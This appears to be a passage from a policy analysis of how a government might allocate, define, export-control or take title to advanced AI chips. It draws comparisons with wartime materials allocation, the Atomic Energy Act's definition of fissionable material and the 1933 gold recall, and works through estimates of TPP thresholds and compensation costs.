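number of chips = the smallest value of *S* / *a* among the four inputs.

The quantities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Input | Supply in one quarter | Needed per chip | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 50,000 wafers | 1/25 of a wafer | 1,250,000 |
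| High-bandwidth memory | 8,000,000 stacks | 8 stacks | 1,000,000 |
| Packaging | 900,000 units | 1 unit | 900,000 |
| New power capacity | 2,200 megawatts | 2 kilowatts | 1,100,000 |

Packaging limits production here, so a government that allocated packaging would control all 900,000 chips. If the packaging companies then expanded by 30%, to 1,170,000 units, memory would become the limit, at one million chips, and packaging allotments would no longer restrain anyone. An agency would have to notice each such change and move its controls to the new limit.

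Allocating the finished chips would be simpler. The War Production Board controlled metal because thousands of different weapons and parts contained it, and nobody could keep track of them all. Advanced AI chips come in a small number of models from a few companies, so a government has little reason to ration the parts. Those companies also keep delivery records, which would serve the same purpose as the mills' reports.

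Power is the one input that has to be available where the chips run. A government could limit the electricity connections it approves for data centres on its territory, wherever the chips came from. But developers can build their own gas-fired power stations, as with most of the supply for the Portsmouth campus, and a megawatt limit would apply equally to AI clusters and ordinary cloud computing.

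### Who the claimants would be

The Defense Department and the Department of Energy, which runs large research computers, would be obvious claimants. The National Science Foundation could speak for universities. The Commerce Department might represent businesses, as the Office of Civilian Supply did in the war, and the State Department could present allied countries' requests.

If chips were allocated this way, businesses would claim most of them. In 1943 the armed services placed most of the important orders, so the government could allot metal through its contracts, from the navy to the shipyard. OpenAI and Meta don't buy their chips to fill government contracts, so the Commerce Department would have to decide directly how much each company received.

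Allotting AI chips to individual companies would resemble the Production Requirements Plan more than the Controlled Materials Plan that replaced it. There would be much less paperwork, since a few large companies buy a big share of AI chips, but each decision would matter far more to the companies concerned. If officials based allotments on past purchases, they would protect the leading companies. If they based them on stated needs, every company would exaggerate, as the claimant agencies did. An auction would avoid both problems but favour the richest bidders.

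High prices could also keep allotment holders from buying chips. The wartime government controlled prices as well as quantities, so a company with an allotment could buy steel at the official price. Under today's Act, chip sellers could charge as much as buyers would pay. A university with an allotment for 1,000 chips would still need $40 million to buy them at $40,000 each. If it could sell the allotment to an AI company, it might well do so.

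### Factories in Taiwan and South Korea

The Board could enforce its plan at the mills because most of them were in the United States. But TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where an American official can't order a factory to refuse a customer. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory.

The United States could enforce allotments through its own chip designers instead. Congress could forbid Nvidia, an American company, to sell chips to anyone without an allotment. Export rules already apply to some foreign factories because those factories use American technology, and the January 2026 export rule attaches supply conditions to chip sales to China. These measures would give the government considerable power over who receives American-designed chips, but not over how many chips TSMC makes or for whom. Taiwan could reserve some capacity for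 its own companies, and a war or earthquake there could make every allotment worthless.

Foreign governments might accept such a system if they had a share in it. In 1951 the United States and other non-communist countries set up the International Materials Conference, which recommended how to divide scarce metals such as copper and nickel among nations but could not enforce its recommendations. The United States had a strong bargaining position because it was a major producer of copper as well as a major buyer. For chips, the countries with the factories would have that strong position, and South Korea and Taiwan might reasonably ask for a say in how American companies use the chips they make.

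### Computing time rented by the hour

Steel was hard to reuse once a shipyard had welded it into a hull. But a chip can run a hospital's software and train a language model an hour later, so an allotment that controls only the chip's sale would not control how it is used.

A government would therefore have to allocate time as well. A chip running around the clock provides 2,160 hours in a 90-day quarter, so a cloud company with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million hours to rent. The government might allot a drug company one million of them, the equivalent of 463 chips running full-time. The drug company would give its allotment number when it rented the machines, and the cloud company would fill the steel mill's 1943 role by checking the number and counting the hours.

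The drug company could still resell its hours to an AI developer. If 20 customers did so, the developer would have 20 million hours, enough to run about 9,300 chips for the whole quarter. The cloud company might notice if all these accounts suddenly wanted closely connected machines, which a large training run usually needs. It would be much less likely to notice if the developer used the hours to answer its users' questions, because that work can run on many separate machines.

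Some of the biggest users, such as Google and Meta, run their own models on chips in their own data centres instead of renting, so there is no outside supplier to check an allotment number. Officials would have to rely on the companies' internal records or inspect what the machines were doing. Inspection would be harder than it was in 1943, when an inspector could see whether a shipyard was building a landing craft, because servers look the same whatever they are computing.

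## Defining what is controlled: isotopes and chip performance

A government that wants to own, allocate or license something has to define it first. Congress defined fissionable material in one sentence in 1946, and the definition has hardly changed since. Since October 2022, the US government has defined the AI chips it controls by their performance. It has revised that definition repeatedly, often because Nvidia had designed a chip that fell just outside it.

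### The definition of 1946

In section 5(a)(1) of the Atomic Energy Act, the US Congress defined fissionable material as "plutonium", "uranium enriched in the isotope 235", any other material that the Commission found "capable of releasing substantial quantities of energy through nuclear chain reaction", and anything artificially enriched by one of these materials. The definition excluded source material, which meant uranium, thorium and whatever else the Commission judged "peculiarly essential" to making fissionable material. The Commission needed the President's approval to add a source material but not to add a fissionable one.

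Congress set no minimum level of enrichment. Natural uranium, at about 0.7% uranium-235, could be private property, but uranium at 0.8% belonged to the Commission, although nobody could make a bomb from it. The rule was easy to apply because enriched uranium had to come from an enrichment plant, and the government owned all of those.

The power to add materials has mattered little. In the 1954 Act, Congress itself named uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium. A bomb could also use neptunium-237, but American regulators have never classed it as special nuclear material. According to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*, the 1946 definitions survive with only slight changes in wording.

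The Act's definitions of fissile material have lasted because they are based on physics. Every atom of uranium-235 has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, which is why a slow neutron can split it. A manufacturer can't redesign the atom so that it falls outside the legal definition but works as well in a bomb.

### The 20% line and significant quantities

Regulators later needed to distinguish uranium by how dangerous it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts uranium as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more. The main reason is critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare sphere of uranium, the critical mass is about 50 kilograms at 93% enrichment and nearly 800 kilograms at 20%. The 20% threshold is a poor guide to the effort of enrichment, since a plant that has reached it has already done about 90%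 of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

Reactor designers have stayed just under this limit, much as chip designers later did with theirs. Many research reactors burn uranium enriched to 19.75%. In 2024 the physicist R. Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that several hundred kilograms of such fuel might be enough for a weapon, and that a limit of 10 to 12% would be safer for power reactors. They questioned where the limit should be, but the properties of uranium at a given enrichment have not changed since regulators set it.

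The IAEA also uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium | 75 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

These figures depend on a judgement about the bomb-maker's skill. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough. For decades, critics have wanted the IAEA to lower its figures, but it has kept them.

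### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

*M* is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform in a second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. *b* is the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by *b* stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed on longer numbers.

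The server version of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

On 8-bit numbers, it does 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same answer. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which rely on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count them.

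Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistors. The H100's main chip covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is

15,832 / 814 ≈ 19.4.

BIS uses performance density because a buyer can connect several small chips to do the work of one large one. A rule based only on TPP per chip would not cover the small chips.

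### The export thresholds from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China its best-selling AI chip, the A100, or the forthcoming H100. In October BIS issued a general rule requiring a licence to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. A much lower threshold, 8 trillion operations a second, belonged to a separate and milder category of controls, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out.

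A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia designed chips that met only one. Within weeks it announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the same cut. Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but each chip could calculate as fast as before.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China? |
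|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | From August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | From October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | From August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | From April 2025 |

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these criteria and dropped link speed. A data-centre chip belonged to the top category if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second test covered chips a third as powerful as the A100 but about as dense. A lower category included chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

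Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, so it would avoid the lower category if its density stayed under 3.2. This required a chip larger than 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon and disabled much of its processing power, so the density rule in effect gave Nvidia a reason to waste silicon.

The H20 calculated at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its memory was faster. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users, a difference that TPP did not measure.

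BIS next put high-bandwidth memory itself under control, in a December 2024 rule that Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. By August the government had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

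Manufacturers have also designed gaming cards to stay under the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that compliant cards were still one of China's two ways to get Nvidia computing power in November 2026, along with renting abroad.

A designer could also lie about a chip's performance to the factory that makes it. Since January 2025 the rules have presumed that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless someone with the right standing shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS made this presumption harder to overcome for designers linked to China and some other countries.

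### The January 2026 rule for sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to send controlled chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now considers exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same TPP of 15,832. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit.

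The exporter has to accept several conditions:

- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from its first commercial sale there.
- Exports may not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment to confirm the performance figures.
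- The buyer may not be a military user, and has to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia has sold 600,000 H200s to American customers, it may send up to 300,000 to China. The limit can't fall, even if Americans stop buying the H200, because past sales still count.

The 50% limit also makes it pointless to design a chip for China alone, as was done with the A800, H800 and H20, at least if the chip needs a licence. A product with no American sales would have an export limit of zero, and the rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

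The priority for American customers resembles the priority ratings of the Second World War, except that the government enforces it by refusing an export licence. The condition delays sales to Chinese customers only if Nvidia doesn't have enough H200s for everyone.

### The November 2026 rule for rented computing

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In October 2023, BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but it did not say that renting out computing time counted. It now maintains that the ban always covered some of these arrangements.

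Under an interim rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies controlled chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from certain countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these as Macau and 24 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

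Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of each controlled chip. In H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives roughly the same number and calls it a very small cluster. The limit is about 333 chips for the faster B200.

A company could try to stay below the limit by spreading its chips across several buildings, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is too little for the supplier to need a licence. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs one.

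If the company instead rents 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, it has 7,000 chips and no supplier has to apply. It would struggle to train one large model on them but could use them to answer its customers' questions. The small-facility exception of 1946 had a similar weakness.

How the limit applies is less clear when several Chinese companies rent from the same site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as adding together the access of all such companies at the site. Katten describes the limit as applying to "a" company and advises data centres to keep a separate total for each customer group. Two unrelated companies renting 400 H100s each at one site would exceed the limit on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

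The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Singapore starts to rent more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, whoever imported the chips. Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Suppliers need to ask who the customers are, because BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information.

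Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media site, is exempt if the supplier reports it. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the largest tenant of the main operator of the Malaysian sites, so the rule's effect may depend largely on how strictly BIS checks what the chips are used for. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent computing.

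BIS may also lack the legal power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress never passed the bill.

### Monthly reports and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are likely to divert them. A supplier doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but it must send BIS a monthly report by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). That list contains no serial numbers,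 so BIS would learn how many chips went to Malaysia but could not use the reports to identify a particular chip that turned up in China.

BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. The repealed parts sorted countries into tiers, capped the total TPP that many of them could import, and put the weights of some advanced models under export control. BIS kept its authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

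The Diffusion Rule had let a company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that, but it applies only to computing provided to companies from listed countries, so a French company can rent 50,000 H100s in Norway without involving BIS.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

BIS has also tried to define clusters. KPMG (2022) reports that in October 2022 BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, so about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The space limit is the volume of a 4,160-square-foot room with a 10-foot ceiling. The definition fits a machine in one hall better than a cluster spread over a campus. The idea of linked data centres covers that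 kind of cluster.

Other laws set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later rounds of training. Both laws impose safety duties on developers but do not regulate who owns the hardware.

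The number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*,

where *n* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's top speed, *u* is the share of that speed achieved in practice and *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose a developer has 757 H100s, just under the November limit, and achieves 40% of their 16-bit speed. It would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. With 20,000 H100s, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 146 days.

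| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement | One chip | 4,800 TPP | 0.3 |
| January 2026 rule | One chip | 21,000 TPP | 1.3 |
| November 2026 rule | Computing provided to listed companies | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |
| EU AI Act | One training run | 10²⁵ operations | 757 for 386 days |
| California law | One training run | 10²⁶ operations | 757 for 10.6 years |

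A limit on chips is the easiest to check, since a laboratory can test a chip before it ships. A limit on clusters requires the regulator to know who uses each data centre and how the sites are connected. A limit on training runs comes closest to the capability that worries governments, but regulators depend mostly on the developer's own records, and the operations leave no physical trace in the finished model. This limit also excludes the computing used to run the model after training.

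### Must a performance line keep moving?

The history of export control supports the view that a definition based on chip performance must change over time. In the 1990s the United States restricted computers by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of operations a second. The limit for military buyers in countries such as China rose from 2,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. Officials eventually abandoned the measure itself. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure could not keep up with changes in computer design, and that it rated cheap machines built from ordinary processors as equal to specialised ones with more military value.

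BIS has not changed the 4,800 TPP threshold, which appears in the October 2022 rule and again in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It has changed the conditions around the threshold, replacing link speed with density in 2023 and later taking account of memory. These changes responded more to chips designed to get around the rules than to faster chips. But a fixed threshold covers more products as chips improve. In 2022 few chips besides the A100 and H100 exceeded 4,800 TPP, and now some gaming cards do.

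The performance threshold for controlled chips has to move over time, up or down depending on its purpose. If the United States wants its chips to stay ahead of China's, it can raise the threshold as its own chips improve. The January 2026 rule did roughly this when it opened the way for H200 exports after the B200 had replaced the H200 at the frontier. If a government instead wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of private hands, it has to keep lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let people do the same thing with less computing.

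Defenders of performance limits can reply that a limit on total performance avoids much of this trouble. Twelve million TPP is the same amount of computing whether it comes from 758 H100s or 333 B200s, so a faster chip doesn't make the limit obsolete, and a manufacturer gains little by making each chip a bit slower. The IAEA's 25 kilograms likewise don't depend on how many containers hold the uranium.

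This reply is partly right, but the total still depends on how controlled chips are defined, because only those chips count towards it. Ten thousand chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would add up to 15 million, but each would fall below the export thresholds, so their total under the November rule would be zero.

TPP also measures a rate, whereas a significant quantity is a fixed amount. A developer with half as many chips can often train the same model by taking twice as long, but someone with half a critical mass of plutonium can't make up for the shortage by waiting. The EU's and California's limits avoid this problem by counting total operations, which makes them closer to a significant quantity than the November limit is.

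Even a count of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed ability. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given task every year. After three years, 12 million TPP would do what 96 million does now. To hold users to the same ability, BIS would have to cut the limit from 12 million to 1.5 million, or about 95 H100s. Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, but physics sets a minimum amount, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI.

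A changing performance threshold would cause more trouble in an ownership law than in export law, where a manufacturer mostly loses future sales when the government tightens the threshold. In 1946 Congress could afford to promise compensation for newly listed substances because hardly anyone owned any. But if the government owned every chip above a performance threshold, it would have to buy more chips from companies already using them each time it lowered the threshold.

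## Taking title to chips that are already sold

In 1946 Congress could claim all the country's plutonium in a single clause because hardly anyone outside the government had any. AI chips already have private owners, who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them. If Congress passed a similar law for chips, the government would have to find them, pay for them, and keep the businesses that depend on them running.

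### How much compute there is and who owns it

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips by how many Nvidia H100s would match their top speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, since chips take months to install. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and would reach about 60 million by the end of 2026 if it tripled again.

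Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the total to five American companies. The table combines its estimates with Epoch AI's figure for Meta. The second and last rows are calculated by subtraction.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 7 | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% |
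| Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4.7 | 24% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented from cloud companies. A law that transferred title to the government would therefore take chips from companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, and the AI developers would rent them from the government instead.

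About a quarter of the world's AI compute is outside the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. These figures come from a list of known clusters, which Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate covers 10 to 20% of the world total, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. China's 15% is three times its share in the table, partly because the two datasets cover different chips and dates. Europe has very little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana.

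American companies own many of the chips abroad. Congress could order Amazon to give up title to chips in Ireland, but an Irish court might not recognise the transfer. Courts usually give effect to a foreign government's seizure only if the property was in that government's territory at the time.

### Gaming cards

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its totals, although some people use them for AI. Nvidia's sales outside data centres, which include gaming cards, came to $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That was 7% of the company's revenue.

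The cards could still add up to a lot of compute. Suppose people own 100 million recent gaming cards with an average TPP of 1,000, roughly that of a mid-range card. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so together the cards would equal

100,000,000 × 1,000 / 15,832 ≈ 6.3 million H100s,

or almost a third of the data-centre stock at the end of 2025. But they are in millions of separate homes, and home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model across them in the usual way. If Congress took only chips above the export threshold of 4,800 TPP, nearly all gamers could keep their cards, and the government would miss little of the compute that matters for frontier AI.

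### What compensation would cost

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a good starting point because the company sells most of the world's AI compute. That revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026), and Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. Both figures include sales of the networking equipment that connects the chips, which the government would also need.

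Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. The calculation below assumes that chips lose their value evenly over five years, so that a chip bought for price *P* is worth

*V* = *P* × (1 − *a* / 5)

after *a* years. Revenue for November 2025 to April 2026 is an estimate from Nvidia's forecast and its later growth rate.

| Period of sale | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Average age in October 2026 (years) | Value left ($ billion) |
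|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 15 | 4.25 | 2 |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | 48 | 3.25 | 17 |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 115 | 2.25 | 63 |
| February 2025 to January 2026 | 189 | 1.25 | 142 |
| February to October 2026 | 272 | 0.4 | 251 |
| Total | 639 | | 475 |

Other companies' chips are harder to value. Nvidia made 65.5% of the compute that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so the others made about half as much as Nvidia. Their chips cost their owners much less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $25,000 and Google's TPU v6e, which is rated almost as fast, at about $4,100. The TPU costs less because Google designs it and buys it from its manufacturing partner.

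If the other designers' chips cost a third as much as Nvidia's for the same computing power, they would add about $83 billion. If a court valued them by their computing power instead, they would add $250 billion. The world's stock would therefore be worth $560 billion to $725 billion, and the three-quarters of it in the United States would be worth $420 billion to $545 billion.

The owners would probably ask for more than the value shown in their accounts. Courts instead award what a willing buyer would pay on the day of the taking, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. If used chips were worth what their owners paid for them, the American stock could cost up to $730 billion.

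The lower range would be 6 to 8% of the federal government's annual spending of a little over $7 trillion, or roughly half of annual military spending. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would pay $19 billion to $25 billion a year in interest. The United States could afford this, but the equipment would wear out in a few years.

The cost would about double if the government also took the buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and chips account for about half of that. Delay would also raise the cost, because at the October rate of sales the American stock gains almost $70 billion in value every quarter, even at the lower valuation and after depreciation. Companies that expected the law might also send their next chips to data centres abroad.

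### The Constitution and the steel mills

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause covers movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season, to keep prices up. The growers kept a right to some of the proceeds, but the Court ruled that the government had taken the raisins and had to pay for them.

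The government does not normally have to pay owners when it only restricts what they can do with their property. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, partly because the owners could keep the objects. A law that required licences for AI chips, or limited their sale, would therefore usually cost the government much less than one that took title to them.

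The government has sometimes kept compensation down by controlling prices before taking property. During the Second World War, the Army requisitioned black pepper from a trading company that wanted 22 cents a pound. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that the official maximum price, less than 7 cents, was normally fair compensation. The government can't currently limit compensation for AI chips this way because they have no official maximum price.

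A second constitutional problem is who has the power to take the chips. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept title, and their presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no authority to do this. No law allowed the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving the president that power.

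The same ruling would apply to a president who seized data centres by executive order. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the president allocate chips, but not take ownership of them.

If Congress itself transferred title to the chips to the government, as it did for fissile material in 1946, the Court's objection in the steel case, that the President had acted without Congress, would no longer apply. The government would still have to pay the owners. Those who thought the payment too low could sue, and the Treasury pays such judgments from a permanent fund without a new vote in Congress. The government would owe the chips' value on the day it took them, plus interest, even if they were worthless by the time the case ended.

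Leaving the old managers in place would not remove the duty to pay either. The government took control of the coal mines in 1943, also to prevent strikes, and Pewee Coal, a small company, kept running its mine under federal control. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay the company for a resulting loss of about $2,200.

### The gold recall of 1933 and 1934

The United States once took title to gold, a widely held good. This is a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made, that a government cannot own something that millions of people and businesses use. In early 1933 Americans could still exchange paper dollars for gold coins at $20.67 an ounce. Many did so as banks failed, and the country's gold reserves shrank.

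On 5 April President Franklin Roosevelt ordered everyone to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to a bank by 1 May. Certificates were paper claims on the Treasury's gold. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The banks paid the full official price in ordinary money. The order exempted:

- up to $100 in coins and certificates per person, or almost five ounces of gold;
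- rare coins of special value to collectors;
- gold that industries, professions and artists needed for their work, so that dentists could still make fillings and jewellers could make rings.

The Treasury withdrew the $100 exemption in December. In January 1934 Congress passed the Gold Reserve Act, which transferred title to the gold from the Federal Reserve banks to the United States. The next day Roosevelt raised the official price to $35 an ounce. The government made a profit of about $2.8 billion on its gold, and people who had obeyed the order got none of it.

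Compliance was substantial but incomplete. According to official figures, about $570 million in gold coins was in circulation at the end of February 1933, and about $290 million had not come back when statisticians stopped counting it in January 1934. Officials assumed that most of the missing coins had been lost, melted down or taken abroad over the years. Some people must also have hidden theirs, but nobody knows how many.

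Some of the gold came back before Roosevelt's order. In March the Federal Reserve announced that it would list people who had recently withdrawn gold and not returned it, and customers queued at the banks to hand it in. The government could find these people because banks knew who had made large withdrawals. Nvidia's delivery records could similarly help it find who has the chips.

The government prosecuted few people. The best-known defendant was Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer with thousands of ounces of gold at Chase National Bank, which refused to return it to him. He was charged with failing to surrender the gold, but a judge threw out the charge because the President had signed the order and the law required the Treasury secretary to sign it. The government then issued a new order with the right signature, and Campbell lost his gold.

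In another dispute, a man named Nortz had surrendered gold certificates and received their face value, $106,300. He argued that the gold they represented was worth $170,634 and sued for the difference. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1935, finding that he had lost nothing by receiving dollars because he could not lawfully have kept the gold or sold it freely in the United States.

A government might try the same approach with chips by banning private sales and then offering a low price. But Nortz's claim depended on a market that the government had lawfully closed under its power over money. An owner of AI chips could point to the rent the chips were earning and to buyers in other countries.

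The gold recall shows that a government can take title to something that people hold in millions of homes. It is weaker evidence that a government could do the same with things people are using. Most of the gold that people surrendered had been in storage, and the paper money they received for it could buy the same things. Money would not replace the chips a hospital needs to run its software. The government mostly let owners keep gold that had a practical use, as in dentistry.

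Wide civilian use therefore does not rule out public ownership of chips, but it leaves the government two realistic choices. It can exempt ordinary users, as it did with dentists, or take title and let them keep using the chips under a lease, as it did with utilities' uranium until the 1970s.

### Few owners, many claims

Chips would be easier to find than gold, because the government could reach most of the compute through five companies and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a bag of coins. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share was 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

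More recent sales suggest that ownership may be spreading out. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But Google and Amazon also make their own chips, so Nvidia's sales understate how much compute the biggest companies are adding.

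A company may not be the only owner of the chips in its own building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that developers and outside investors own some data centres jointly with technology companies, and that others serve as security for loans. Suppose a cloud company bought $10 billion worth of chips and still owes $7 billion on them. If the government takes the chips when they are worth $6 billion and pays that amount, the lenders will claim all of it, and the company will have no chips and still owe $1 billion.

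Compensation would thus have to pass through thousands of contracts to reach the right people. In the 1933 gold recall, by contrast, a bank clerk could weigh a bag of coins and pay whoever brought it in.

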